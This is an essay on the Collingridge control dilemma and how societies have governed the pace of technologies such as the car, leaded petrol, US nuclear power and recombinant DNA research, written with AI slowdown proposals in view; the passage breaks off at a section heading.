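# Deciding how fast AI should advance: the control dilemma and the record of governing technology

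## The control dilemma and what it means to govern a technology's pace

The control dilemma, or Collingridge dilemma, is an argument about why societies find it hard to steer new technologies. David Collingridge, a researcher in the Technology Policy Unit of the University of Aston in Birmingham, set it out in 1980 in *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is young, it is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, the technology is so embedded in economic and social life that changing it is slow and expensive. Writers on technology policy have cited the argument ever since. The proposals made from 2023 to 2026 to slow the development of artificial intelligence face this dilemma, because a society that limits how fast a technology advances usually has to act before it has seen the effects that would justify acting.

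### The argument and a missing premise

Collingridge started from two conditions for avoiding a technology's harms. Someone must know that the technology has, or will have, harmful effects, and someone must be able to change it so as to avoid them. He called the difficulty of meeting both conditions a dilemma but never wrote it out as one. The philosopher Marvin Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, did it for him. In slightly different words, the argument runs:

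- *Information premise.* Early in a technology's life, nobody can predict its effects well enough to justify controlling it.
- *Power premise.* By the time the effects are apparent, control has become costly and slow.
- *Conclusion.* Controlling a technology is therefore difficult at any stage and, in Collingridge's phrase, "not rarely impossible".

The conclusion doesn't quite follow. Call *K* the date at which people know enough to justify acting, and *P* the date after which acting costs more than anyone will pay. The dilemma holds when *K* is later than *P*. If *K* comes first, control is both justified and affordable for *P* minus *K* years, and the two premises don't rule this out. Croy makes this kind of argument, saying that most technologies fall somewhere between ignorance and belated certainty, and that prediction improves gradually. An electric car in 1990 was new, but its effects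 were far easier to forecast than those of the petrol car in 1908. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (Liebert and Schmidt, 2010) makes the related criticism that Collingridge is not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean. It also criticizes him for picturing control as something politicians do to a technology from outside, as if the researchers building it had no influence over it.

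So the dilemma is best read as a claim about where the dates *K* and *P* usually fall relative to each other. The strength of that claim depends on what moves them.

### How the car became hard to change

*P* comes closer through what Collingridge called entrenchment, the build-up of capital, habits, dependent technologies and interests that makes a technology hard to change. His example was the car. In 1908 designers could alter it easily, but nobody could foresee how mass motoring would affect the air. Seventy years later the effects were known, but the car had become hard to change.

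Around 1900, steam, electric and petrol engines were competing to power the car. Foreman-Peck's *'Technological lock-in' and the power source for the motor car* (1996) raises the possibility that a minor difference in conditions at the time would have made another engine dominant. *Locked into the car* (2018), from the Australian Council of Learned Academies, credits the petrol car's success to interchangeable components, mass production, low prices and very effective marketing. Sunk capital also helped petrol stay dominant. A factory tooled for one engine is worth much less for making another, and its owner has already spent the money. The old design therefore only has to cover its running costs, while a rival also has to cover the cost of a new factory.

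There were also increasing returns. Each car sold helped make the next one cheaper and gave someone a reason to open another filling station, which made the next car more useful. American registrations rose from about 8,000 in 1900 to almost 500,000 in 1910.

Other technologies then grew up around the car and came to depend on it, so changing one meant changing many. Liebert and Schmidt compare a technology in this state to a train on a track. Exhaust control is a small example. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Timeline of Major Accomplishments in Transportation, Air Pollution, and Climate Change*, lead in petrol could destroy the catalytic converters that carmakers began fitting in 1975. The country therefore had to change its fuel as well to clean the exhaust.

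Finally, organised interests may try to delay or block regulation. EPA's *Decision of the Administrator* (1973) deals with applications from American Motors, Chrysler, Ford, General Motors and International Harvester to suspend the exhaust standards due in 1975. Mike Sutton recounts in *Chemistry World* that the Lead Industries Association asked Congress to drop or delay legislation on leaded petrol after Herbert Needleman began publishing research in 1979 that linked children's lead exposure to lower IQ scores.

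### The clean-up

The car is a good example of entrenchment, but it fits the control dilemma poorly because late control of its exhaust worked. In the early 1950s a Californian researcher traced the smog over Los Angeles to traffic. A typical new car then emitted nearly 13 grams of hydrocarbons and 87 grams of carbon monoxide per mile. In 1970 Congress required a 90 per cent cut in emissions from new cars by 1975. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2016) notes that no technology existed that could deliver such cuts. Economists call such rules "technology-forcing". The case for them was that the market would not produce the cuts on its own. Johnson, in *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile*, cites Phil Myers, the president of the Society of Automotive Engineers, who wrote in 1970 that individual buyers would not choose to pay more for a cleaner car.

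A regulator that acts late knows the harm a technology does but may still not know how to remedy it. The law let EPA suspend the standards for one year if carmakers could not meet them, so the agency had to find out what carmakers were able to do, and it held hearings on the question between 1972 and 1975. Vinsel writes in *Establishing the State of the Art* that since 1969 a legal settlement had barred the companies from sharing research on emission controls, which left an information vacuum.

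Congress and regulators both delayed the deadline until amendments in 1977 fixed the final standards, according to MECA's *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program*, a history by the trade association of emission-control manufacturers. New cars first met the amended standards in 1981, some thirty years after the discovery about smog. New passenger vehicles are now 98 to 99 per cent cleaner for most tailpipe pollutants than those of the 1960s, according to EPA's *Accomplishments and Successes of Reducing Air Pollution from Transportation*, which also puts the benefits of cutting transport emissions at nine dollars for every dollar spent. EPA is assessing its own programme, and the nine-to-one ratio comes from federal rules of 2000 to 2012, not from the standards of the 1970s.

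Entrenchment, then, left the car correctable but made some corrections much easier than others. A converter can be fitted to an existing car without changing roads, suburbs or commuting. According to EPA figures, the American population grew by 38 per cent between 1970 and 2002, while vehicle miles travelled grew by 155 per cent. Americans remained dependent on driving, and their cars still emit carbon dioxide, which converters do not remove.

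Lead in petrol poses a different kind of problem for Collingridge. Croy's retelling lists it among the things nobody could have anticipated in 1908, but nobody proposed it until the 1920s. When General Motors did, alarmed scientists urged the government to investigate, according to the BBC's *Why did we use leaded petrol for so long?* The European Environment Agency's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* recounts how the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson told a conference that lead was as serious a menace to public health as infectious disease, and that conditions would worsen only gradually. The United States still chose leaded petrol in 1925 and did not ban it until 1996. A well-founded warning seems to have come while the decision was still easy to reverse, but people with the power to act on it did not, and the evidence stayed in the hands of people friendly to leaded petrol.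 Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), recall that one scientist, Kehoe, so dominated research on environmental lead in the 1930s that his findings set an erroneous threshold for safe exposure.

### Collingridge's own answer

Most people who cite Collingridge discuss only the dilemma, which was the starting point of his argument. He thought it hopeless to try to escape the dilemma by predicting better, as other writers had, for instance with Bayesian decision theory, which attaches probabilities to outcomes and picks the action with the highest expected value. Someone deciding about a new technology, he argued, cannot even list the possible outcomes. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that knowledge grows through the discovery of error, Collingridge assumed people would make mistakes and asked which ones they could recover from.

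His central recommendation was to prefer correctable decisions ("corrigible" was his word). A decision is highly correctable when people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, when the mistake does little damage in the meantime, and when putting it right is also quick and cheap. Several other pieces of advice belong with this one:

- Keep options open, by developing more than one technical route. Many small units leave more room for manoeuvre than a few huge ones.
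- Choose systems that tolerate error, so that the wrong choice pays almost as well as the right one would have.
- Where nobody knows what a correction would cost, favour low fixed costs, since less money is lost if the choice proves wrong.
- Manage entrenchment, which includes watching established technologies as closely as new ones and being willing to reverse deep commitments.

He also described a trap, the "hedging circle". Electricity planners forecast high growth in demand to guard against a shortage, and build large power stations to meet it. Consumers use more electricity because it is plentiful, so the forecast looks right. Running short seems to be the only error worth fearing, and nobody tests smaller, more flexible alternatives.

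Collingridge admitted that following this advice costs money. Croy objects that nobody can say how much. If no one in 1908 could foresee air pollution, no one could have estimated the cost of monitoring it, and a developer who doesn't know what correctability costs cannot know how much of it to pay for. Collingridge answered that flexibility is a property of the system itself and can be judged without forecasting how the system will fare in the world. Croy replies that flexibility is worth paying for only if the mistakes will be serious, and judging that requires a forecast.

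Both have a point, but about different decisions. Collingridge's signs of inflexibility are long lead times, large units, heavy capital and dependence on specialised infrastructure, and anyone can check for them before building. He found them in system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes, the space shuttle and, most famously, nuclear power. The signs are enough to judge which of two designs will be harder to undo, but judging whether the easier one is worth its extra cost requires some prediction. Croy more modestly proposes that at least some of the alternatives under development should always be correctable. He also thinks it can be reasonable to accept less flexibility when time is short, as in the search for an AIDS treatment.

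Genus and Stirling compared Collingridge's work with the way later writers used it, chiefly in responsible innovation, an approach that builds anticipation and public involvement into research itself. These writers constantly quoted the dilemma and sometimes took up correctability, but said little about the other obstacles he identified. These include competition, which can narrow the field until every firm or country is racing to perfect the same design, and the dogmatism of experts whose work serves the organisations that commission it. The later writers also passed over his incrementalism, the view that a society should avoid decisions it can't take in small steps. Genus and Stirling also saw limits in Collingridge's own work. He wanted affected people to have a say, but never explained how to decide who is affected or how to give them influence over powerful firms. Small steps are also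 poorly suited to problems, such as climate change, that seem to require large and fast ones.

### Four rates, and a direction

Collingridge wrote about controlling technology in general. Controlling its speed is a narrower aim, and "speed" can refer to at least four different rates:

- *Research*: how fast people run experiments and learn from them.
- *Capability*: how fast the best existing version improves.
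- *Release*: how fast developers put new versions into other people's hands.
- *Adoption*: how fast users take them up and come to rely on them.

Pace, in the strict sense, is the rate at which capability grows. Pacing means deliberately limiting that rate, though not necessarily to zero. A pause is a temporary halt to a defined activity.

The distinctions matter because slowing one rate can leave the others unchanged. Rules on testing new medicines, for example, delay their release while research continues. Technologies become entrenched mostly through adoption, so a society worried about entrenchment might slow adoption without slowing research. That would not address a danger that arises in the laboratory before release.

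A technology's direction is a separate matter from its pace. The exhaust standards of the 1970s changed engine design without slowing the spread of cars. Limiting pace may give a neglected alternative time to catch up, but it doesn't ensure that the better design is chosen. Genus and Stirling worry that debates about innovation concentrate on how to carry out the path that incumbent firms already favour, and neglect the choice of path. An argument only about pace could easily repeat that mistake.

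One reason to slow a technology down, according to Croy, is that slow, piecemeal development produces fewer mistakes in a given period and leaves more time to react to each. For example, if a harm from early cars took ten years to appear, one that began with the 8,000 vehicles of 1900 would have become visible in 1910, when about sixty times as many were on the road. Had the fleet only doubled in that decade, there would have been 16,000 vehicles to fix.

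But slowing down doesn't always help. It delays *P*, the date at which change becomes too expensive, but if people learn about the harm only by using the technology, slower adoption also delays *K*, and the window may be no wider than before. Slowing down helps when people keep learning about the harm despite slower adoption, through tests, small-scale use, or waiting for slow effects to appear.

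The control dilemma is also easy to confuse with the "pacing problem", the complaint that technology outruns the law. In a popular 2009 formulation, Larry Downes wrote that technology changes exponentially, while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally. A quicker legislature would narrow that gap. But even a parliament that could pass any law overnight would still face the control dilemma, because in a technology's early years its members would not know which law to pass.

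### Where the dilemma is mild and where it is severe

In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Edward Parson (2016) accepts that there is a tension between knowledge and control but denies that it is equally strong everywhere. He argues that forty years of environmental and safety regulation refute the starkest form of the dilemma, which implies that no society can manage technological risk. He identifies three classes of risk that societies have managed fairly well and three that they have not, but warns that the boundaries are blurry.

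The most ordinary successes involve new technologies that do harm in familiar ways. A factory process may be new, but its fumes follow known chemistry, so regulators can work out the effects without fully understanding the process. Controls still arrive late, but they catch up because the evidence strengthens as the industry grows and because engineers keep making the remedies cheaper. Parson adds that nature must be resilient enough not to collapse in the meantime.

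In *systems with precaution built in*, such as civil aviation, the risk is harder to know. Serious accidents are rare and have complex causes, so neither calculation nor experience reveals the risk reliably. But it is easier to control, because a limited number of competent organisations run the equipment, engineers can add layers of backup, and hardly anyone opposes strict safety in principle. Parson also puts nuclear power in this class, disagreeing with Collingridge, who saw it as the technology most exposed to the dilemma.

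*Extreme risks from scientific research* are the least understood but the most controllable. Before physicists switched on two large particle colliders, a few experts thought the collisions might conceivably set off a process that destroyed the Earth, while others thought this impossible. No past experience could settle the question. But control was strong because the experiments could happen only at two enormous sites, research of this kind depends heavily on public money, and the scientists involved knew one another. Parson acknowledges that these cases may not be successes. The risk assessments may have been sound, or they may have been a formality before a gamble that happened to turn out well.

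*Newly discovered mechanisms of harm* are among the hard cases. Examples include smog and the damage that chlorofluorocarbons, once thought benign, do to the ozone layer. When the mechanism is discovered, the product is already in mass use, honest scientific doubt mixes with commercial resistance, and the state may lack the legal powers it needs. However, a risk can move from one class to another. Once chemists understood smog, car exhaust became a familiar pollutant, and regulators could begin the long process of catching up.

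Other *risks depend on how people respond*. A more fuel-efficient car is cheaper to drive, so people drive more, which can cancel up to a third of the fuel savings. Most of the possible harm from smartphones, or from gene editing of children, comes from what people choose to do, which is hard to predict. Controlling that harm means policing behaviour rather than a product, which conflicts with personal liberty.

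*Weakly defined technologies* present the most extreme version of the same difficulty. Parson's examples include nanotechnology, synthetic biology and artificial intelligence. Each name covers many different activities, so public debate polarises around the name, and a law that targets the name restricts harmless work and misses dangerous work. For example, researchers easily sidestepped clumsy attempts to ban cloning.

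Parson sorted cases he knew into classes without counting how many fit, and his judgments of which ones succeeded are open to dispute. His classes still make the dilemma more useful, because they show that a technology's novelty is a poor guide to how hard it will be to govern. Two other factors matter more: whether anyone understands how the harm comes about, and whether the activity passes through a few places that someone can supervise.

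Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, objected more bluntly in 2018. He regards the control dilemma as little more than the pacing problem with a solution, control in advance, built in. He complains that scholars who call for "upstream" or "anticipatory" governance insist on early action but rarely say what it would be. A few make specific proposals, for a federal robotics commission or an AI development act, but he thinks they want regulators to require permission for things that have harmed no one. He expects people to adapt and "muddle through", as they have before.

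This misrepresents Collingridge. He trusted prediction no more than Thierer does, and he too believed in muddling through, an idea he took from the political scientist Charles Lindblom. They disagree about whether muddling through works without deliberate effort. Collingridge thought trial and error works only on technologies whose errors show up soon and are easy to undo, and that it takes deliberate effort to keep technologies that way.

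The objection applies to much of the later literature. Even Collingridge's tests only rank technologies by how correctable they are, without specifying an authority, a threshold or a date. Parson is more specific. He would have regulators restrict some high-stakes research and uses before the evidence is available, keep every restriction easy to tighten or loosen, and give technically expert bodies some power to change what the rules cover. He concedes that this moves authority from elected bodies towards experts. Genus and Stirling want to move authority towards the people a technology affects instead, but they have no detailed procedure for doing so.

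## Nuclear power: building faster than experience accumulates

Collingridge thought civil nuclear power showed the control dilemma more strongly than any other technology, and he devoted a book to it in 1983. Electricity companies in the United States ordered 75 reactors between 1965 and 1968, most of them several times the size of the reactors then running. But the Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Power in an Age of Uncertainty* (1984), written for Congress, found that every plant then operating or under active construction had been ordered in 1974 or earlier.

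### The rush to order

A 1954 law made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both promoting private nuclear power and keeping it safe. Utilities were slow to respond, because reactors cost more than coal plants and nobody had much experience running them. According to a history from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which succeeded the AEC as regulator, General Electric overcame this caution in 1963 by offering a New Jersey utility a complete 515-megawatt plant, Oyster Creek, at a fixed price of $66 million. General Electric expected to lose money on the deal. Westinghouse copied the offer, and the two companies sold twelve more such plants in three years, losing hundreds of millions of dollars before they stopped.

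The utility's published figures made Oyster Creek look cheaper than coal. Philip Sporn, a former president of a large power company, told Congress that General Electric had extrapolated its price from smaller plants and that competition with Westinghouse had lowered it. Buyers could learn little from the price about what a large reactor cost to build, though they could see how badly General Electric wanted the market.

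Manufacturers justified larger plants by economies of scale, since one big station needs fewer sites, foundations and control rooms than several small ones. They had enlarged coal plants since the early 1950s without waiting to see how the previous size performed, and they now did the same with reactors. Designs went from 500 to 800 to 1,000 megawatts while operating experience stopped at about 200. Figures in the magazine Resources show how far commitments had run ahead by the end of October 1967:

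| Status of American plants | Plants | Total capacity (MW) | Average size (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operable | 16 | 2,800 | 175 |
| Under construction | 17 | 11,600 | about 680 |
| Planned, reactor ordered | 39 | 30,800 | about 790 |
| Announced, no reactor ordered | 15 | 13,200 | 880 |

Utilities had committed to or announced about twenty more megawatts for every megawatt of operable capacity. Oyster Creek began commercial operation only in 1969. In the six years between its order and its opening, the AEC issued construction permits for 38 larger plants, 28 of them between 800 and 1,100 megawatts. By then the method was already failing in the coal industry. One utility executive complained that his company had expected its huge new coal units to run like the old ones, but they "sure as hell don't".

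### A hazard that came with size

A reactor that has shut down still gives off heat from radioactive decay, at first up to about 7 per cent of its previous output. If the cooling water escapes and the emergency cooling also fails, this heat can melt the core. In small reactors, experts trusted the containment building, a steel and concrete shell, to hold in the radioactivity even if the core melted. In 1966 the AEC's outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, began to doubt that it would in large ones. A larger core produces more decay heat, and manufacturers had not enlarged the containment buildings in proportion. Molten fuel might burn through the floor or set off an explosion.

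Years of safe operation at 200 megawatts could not have settled this. The committee found the problem by analysis before any of the large plants had opened, so the lack of information was less severe here than Collingridge's dilemma suggests. But engineers still lacked a test. The AEC had planned to deliberately cut off the coolant to a small reactor in Idaho, and had hoped to have the reactor ready by 1965. By the middle of that year, the meltdown test had slipped to April 1969. An advisory panel warned that the results would come too late to help anyone decide where to put reactors before the early 1970s. A new steering committee on safety research met fourteen times between August and November 1965 without settling its priorities. Its members believed the existing reactors were safe, and the boom in orders had not yet begun.

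The AEC was also reluctant to publicise what it did know. In 1965 it chose not to release an updated study of what a severe accident in a large reactor might do. The following year its commissioners asked the safeguards committee to hold back a letter calling for urgent work on meltdowns, fearing it would alarm the public and harm the industry. The committee agreed, and it approved the two plants that had prompted the letter, provided their emergency cooling was improved.

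### Why mistakes were slow to find and expensive to correct

Nuclear power had all four of Collingridge's signs of inflexibility: long lead times, large units, high capital costs and special infrastructure. Each made mistakes harder to deal with. According to Genus and Stirling, he argued in his later work on scale that such technologies may be cheap once they are in place but become very expensive if the decision to build them was wrong.

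Long lead times magnify forecasting errors. American electricity use had grown by about 7 per cent a year since early in the century. A utility that expects this growth to continue, and needs ten years to build a plant, must prepare for nearly twice today's demand. If demand grows by only 3 per cent a year, the utility ends up with 46 per cent more capacity than it needs. With a lead time of four years, the same mistake leaves a surplus of 16 per cent. Lead times for some reactors came close to fifteen years, and American demand for electricity fell in 1982.

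*Unit size* makes a nuclear project hard to stop partway. A company that has built six of ten small plants can cancel the rest and still run those six, but a partly built reactor generates no electricity. The Washington Public Power Supply System, a group of utilities in the north-west, indefinitely deferred one reactor that was 60 per cent complete, after investing $2.1 billion.

A utility has to spend capital on a nuclear plant before the plant earns anything, and interest mounts with every delay. Because the fuel is cheap, it usually makes sense to run a finished plant even if building it was a mistake. Running it can recover some of the money, but it ties the utility to the technology for decades.

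With *special infrastructure*, an error in one part of the system affects the rest. Reactors need enriched uranium, which came from government-built plants, and they produce highly radioactive spent fuel. The AEC assumed that commercial plants would reprocess this fuel and that a permanent store would take the remaining waste. The country's first commercial reprocessing plant closed in 1972 after six troubled years. That same year, the AEC's plan to store waste in a Kansas salt mine failed because geologists' doubts about the site proved well founded. By then, utilities had ordered dozens of reactors, assuming that someone would take the spent fuel.

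The cost of a safety lesson also depended on how many reactors companies had started before anyone learned it. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975 and the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 both followed sequences of events that nobody had properly understood beforehand. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, operators who understood these sequences could easily have prevented both accidents. Regulators then required changes at other plants, including many that were half built, and the variety of designs made those changes more expensive.

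Some plants cost many times their original estimates, but not all did. Duke Power finished its second McGuire reactor in North Carolina for $900 per kilowatt, less than a third of the cost of the Shoreham plant in New York. Such a large gap within one country's nuclear industry suggests that good management could make up for a lot of inflexibility.

*Big Is Fragile* (Ansar, Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 2017) turns Collingridge's point into a general theory of large investments. It accepts that economies of scale exist, but argues that big projects are disproportionately exposed to things going wrong during their long construction and use, and that the losses can outweigh the savings. The evidence comes from 245 large dams, so it supports the theory for nuclear power only by analogy.

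Collingridge concluded that technologies this inflexible were not worth developing, and that research on the breeder reactor, which makes more fuel than it uses, should stop. But governments knew nuclear power was inflexible when they chose it. Its size and central organisation were part of the appeal, so a clearer warning might have changed few minds.

### France built quickly too

Like the United States, France built many large reactors in a short time. It centralised decisions and kept regulation stable, and its state utility built long runs of nearly identical plants. Construction was comparatively quick. Invention & Technology's *Nuclear Power*, a history of the American industry, uses the French record to argue that the technology's flaws were manageable and that America had pushed it too quickly.

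Arnulf Grubler's *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* (2010) calls France's nuclear programme arguably the most successful of its kind in any industrialised country, yet finds that reactors completed after 1990 cost about 3.5 times as much per megawatt, after inflation, as those of 1974. Grubler calls this rise in costs with experience "negative learning by doing". *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, from the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours nuclear power, objects that people very rarely get worse at a complex task by practising it.

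Escobar Rangel and Leveque offer a way to reconcile the two positions. Using figures from France's national audit office, they find a smaller rise in costs than Grubler did. Moving to larger reactors made construction more expensive, but repeating the same model made it cheaper. If they are right, the French learned from experience but lost part of the benefit each time they changed the design.

The pace of nuclear construction includes both how many reactors a country builds each year and how quickly it changes their designs. France built many reactors a year but, for long stretches, changed their designs slowly. American companies sped up both at once, with four manufacturers and many utilities, and so had fewer chances to repeat a design.

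### Parson's case that the risk was managed well

Money is only part of the record. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson argues that nuclear power is one of the successes of risk management, and he compares deaths:

- *Three Mile Island, 1979.* The projected number of deaths from radiation is zero.
- *Fukushima, 2011.* Projected radiation deaths also round to zero. The evacuation killed roughly fifty people, most of them ill or elderly.
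- *Chernobyl, 1986.* About 35 people died soon after the accident, and Parson expects about 4,000 more to die early from cancer.
- *American coal plants.* Respiratory illness caused by their pollution killed an estimated 23,600 people in 2004 and, after tighter controls, 13,200 in 2010.

He adds that if the United States replaced all its coal plants with Chernobyl-type Soviet reactors, it could have as many as three Chernobyl-scale accidents a year and still save lives.

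Some of these numbers are uncertain. Japanese authorities now attribute more than 2,000 deaths in Fukushima prefecture to the evacuation and the long displacement after it, far more than Parson's figure of fifty. The projected toll for Chernobyl depends on how much harm very small doses of radiation do to very large numbers of people. If the true toll were three times as high, nuclear power would cause as many deaths as the coal it replaced if there were about one Chernobyl a year. No country has had a record nearly that bad, so nuclear power still appears safer than coal.

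Parson attributes nuclear power's safety record to built-in precaution, which he also credits for the safety of civil aviation. Layers of backup can stop most accidents even if nobody has foreseen every way an accident could happen, and having few plants and competent operators makes inspection easier and helps lessons spread. He accepts that this approach may be too cautious in places, that a few decades without many deaths can't prove that a rare catastrophe is unlikely, and that waste disposal and the diversion of material to weapons remain unresolved.

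Parson's point that hardly anyone opposes strict safety in principle describes the mature industry better than that of the 1960s. When the safeguards committee warned in 1965 that a reactor's pressure vessel might burst, manufacturers complained that it was inventing academic problems. The regulators tightened the manufacturing rules anyway, and by 1968 the committee was satisfied that the vessels had become much more reliable. Some of the precaution Parson admires therefore came from experts who kept pressing an unwilling industry.

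Parson and Collingridge largely measure different things. A technology can kill few people and still be ruinously expensive to reverse. Late safety changes helped keep deaths low, but they also made the commitment to nuclear power more expensive to reverse.

### What a slower build-out would have cost

If the AEC had licensed only four plants larger than Oyster Creek and held back the other 34 until the first of the four had run for two years, the main downside would have been more years of burning coal.

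Parson's figures allow a rough estimate of the deaths caused by delaying a reactor. American coal plants generated about 1,850 billion kilowatt-hours in 2010, which gives about seven deaths per billion. A 1,000-megawatt reactor running 60 per cent of the time produces about 5.3 billion kilowatt-hours a year. If coal replaces it, each year of delay causes about 37 deaths at the 2010 rate, or about 63 at the 2004 rate, and adds roughly 5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. For 34 plants averaging 850 megawatts, each delayed by three years, the total is between 3,000 and 5,500 deaths and about 450 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Closing a working reactor early causes about as many deaths per year if coal replaces it, and the owner has already paid to build it.

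Two assumptions in this estimate are open to dispute. Coal plants had weaker pollution controls in the 1970s than in 2004, so the death rate may be too low. Assuming that coal would have replaced every missing kilowatt-hour makes the total too high, because demand was lower than utilities had forecast and some of the plants were barely needed.

The largest uncertainty is what would have happened after 1974. A slower, steadier build-out would have displaced less coal in the 1970s, but if it had avoided the worst overruns and kept utilities ordering reactors, it could have displaced enough additional coal in later decades to save lives overall. The Office of Technology Assessment thought in 1984 that a guaranteed, controlled rate of expansion could remove much of the public's hostility to nuclear power. But nobody can show that the orders would have continued, since high interest rates and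 weak demand would have hurt a smaller industry too.

### Whether slower scaling would have taught more

Under the control dilemma, holding back the 34 plants would have been worthwhile if people had learned enough to change course before change became too expensive. They probably would have learned enough about construction costs. Building four large plants was enough to show that the turnkey prices were misleading and that big reactors took longer to build than expected, and utilities would have found this out when they had committed to only four plants instead of 38.

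The committee had raised its doubts about containment by 1966, without needing experience from large plants. Delaying construction would have helped resolve them only if the AEC had used the time to finish its tests, which were late because of tight budgets and unsettled priorities. By contrast, experts recognised the sequences of events behind the Browns Ferry and Three Mile Island accidents only when they happened. A smaller fleet would have taken longer to accumulate the years of operation in which such rare accidents occur, but it would have had fewer plants to rebuild afterwards.

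A slower pace would probably not have changed the type of reactor the industry adopted. Several designs were still competing in the mid-1950s, but by 1963 the two leading manufacturers had committed to reactors cooled by ordinary water, a design Westinghouse had developed for submarines. Delaying larger versions of these reactors would have done little to help the competing designs.

In 1973 the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission limited new reactors to 3,800 megawatts of heat, or roughly 1,300 of electricity, "until sufficient experience is gained" with large plants (*Power Levels of Water-Cooled Nuclear Power Plants*, 1973). This was pacing in the strict sense, because companies could keep building reactors but could not make them larger. In *Scaling and Learning in Nuclear Energy*, Spinrad gives the underlying principle that how large engineers can build depends on what they have learned. But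 the largest plants had already grown from about 600 megawatts of electricity in 1965 to 1,300, so the limit fixed reactors at the size that had caused the concern. It came about a year before successful orders ended.

The AEC could have acted sooner, because no company could build a reactor without its permit. That gave it more control over the pace of construction than most regulators have. But in 1966 its commissioners were more worried that slow licensing would disrupt the boom in reactor orders.

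## Two pauses in biology: recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research

The United States limited the size of its nuclear reactors only after utilities had ordered dozens of large ones. A year later, in July 1974, a group of American biologists asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain genetic experiments before anyone had been harmed. Their colleagues did so for seven months. In October 2014, the US government paused funding for research that might make influenza and two other kinds of virus more dangerous. The pause lasted more than three years.

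Both pauses held back research itself, at a stage when stopping was cheap and almost nobody could say how large the danger was.

### The Berg letter

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice a foreign gene into a plasmid, a small loop of DNA separate from a bacterium's chromosome. They then put the plasmid into a bacterium, which copied the plasmid whenever it divided. The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, which lives in the human gut and exchanges genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease.

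Donald Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, while it drew up rules for recombinant DNA research. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), he traces the alarm to an experiment that Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, was planning in 1971. Berg intended to put DNA from a monkey virus, which causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, telephoned to object, and Berg postponed that step after consulting other scientists. At a conference in 1973, Herbert Boyer described a much easier way of joining DNA, and someone called out, "Now we can combine any DNA." The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the Academy put Berg in charge.

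The committee's answer was a letter to scientific journals, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues' *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974). Its eleven signatories asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment:

- *Type 1*: building new plasmids that could give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin genes that their strain lacked, or that combined resistances to useful drugs in ways not already found in nature.
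- *Type 2*: joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to plasmids or to other viral DNA that could copy itself.

Because many animal cells contain sequences also found in tumour viruses, they asked scientists to weigh carefully any plans to join ordinary animal DNA to bacterial DNA, but did not ask them to stop. They acknowledged that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the delay would mean forgoing some worthwhile experiments.

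The pause was to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to stop the new molecules from spreading. The signatories also asked NIH to set up a committee to study the risks and write guidelines. They called for an international meeting early in 1975, so anyone who stopped work in July 1974 knew roughly when the pause would be discussed again.

The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as universally observed, but this can be known only of laboratories that worked openly. According to Cobb's *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (2025), the Soviet Union had already begun a secret programme to develop biological weapons with recombinant DNA.

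### Asilomar: from a halt to a scale

The meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Berg finalised the invitation list, and about 150 scientists attended, roughly 90 of them American. Sixteen journalists also attended, on condition that they published nothing until the meeting ended.

By then some of the scientists behind the pause wanted it over. James Watson, who had signed the letter, called for an end to the moratorium, and Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked what had changed in six months. There was very little new evidence. Two British bacteriologists presented experiments suggesting that K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. The more important advance was the idea of biological containment, which means working with bacteria, viruses and plasmids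 too crippled to survive outside the laboratory. Sydney Brenner, of the Molecular Biology Laboratory in Cambridge, England, led a session on it. One group of specialists stayed up late and had a safer carrier designed on paper by morning.

So the pause did little to meet the letter's first condition, a better evaluation of the hazards, but it made real progress on the second, a way to stop the molecules from spreading.

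The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) made it a principle that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. It set out four levels of containment.

| Level | Expected hazard | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Well understood and very small | Ordinary hospital-laboratory practice: coats, no eating, prompt disinfection |
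| Low | New kinds of organism, but probably no more harmful or harder to treat | Restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates aerosols |
| Moderate | Significant potential to cause disease or disrupt ecosystems | Gloves, air pressure kept below that outside, hosts that multiply poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Potentially severe disease or ecological damage | Air locks, showers on leaving, treated air and waste, rigorously tested hosts |

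Random fragments of mammalian DNA went into the moderate level because they might contain hidden viruses. The organisers admitted that their risk estimates would be intuitive at first. They wanted protection to start at its strictest and change as knowledge grew. They also kept some experiments on hold: copying DNA from highly dangerous organisms, copying toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that might make a harmful product.

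The final session had to finish by noon. The evening before, lawyers had warned the scientists about lawsuits and outside regulators. Fredrickson writes that this strengthened the scientists' resolve to show that they could finish what they had begun. Brenner proposed a vote on the words "the pause is over", and an overwhelming majority agreed. The lunch bell had already rung when Berg called for a show of hands on the whole statement, and Stanley Cohen, another signatory of the 1974 letter, was protesting that he could not support wording he hadn't seen. Four or five people voted against the statement.

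### Guidelines that nobody could easily change

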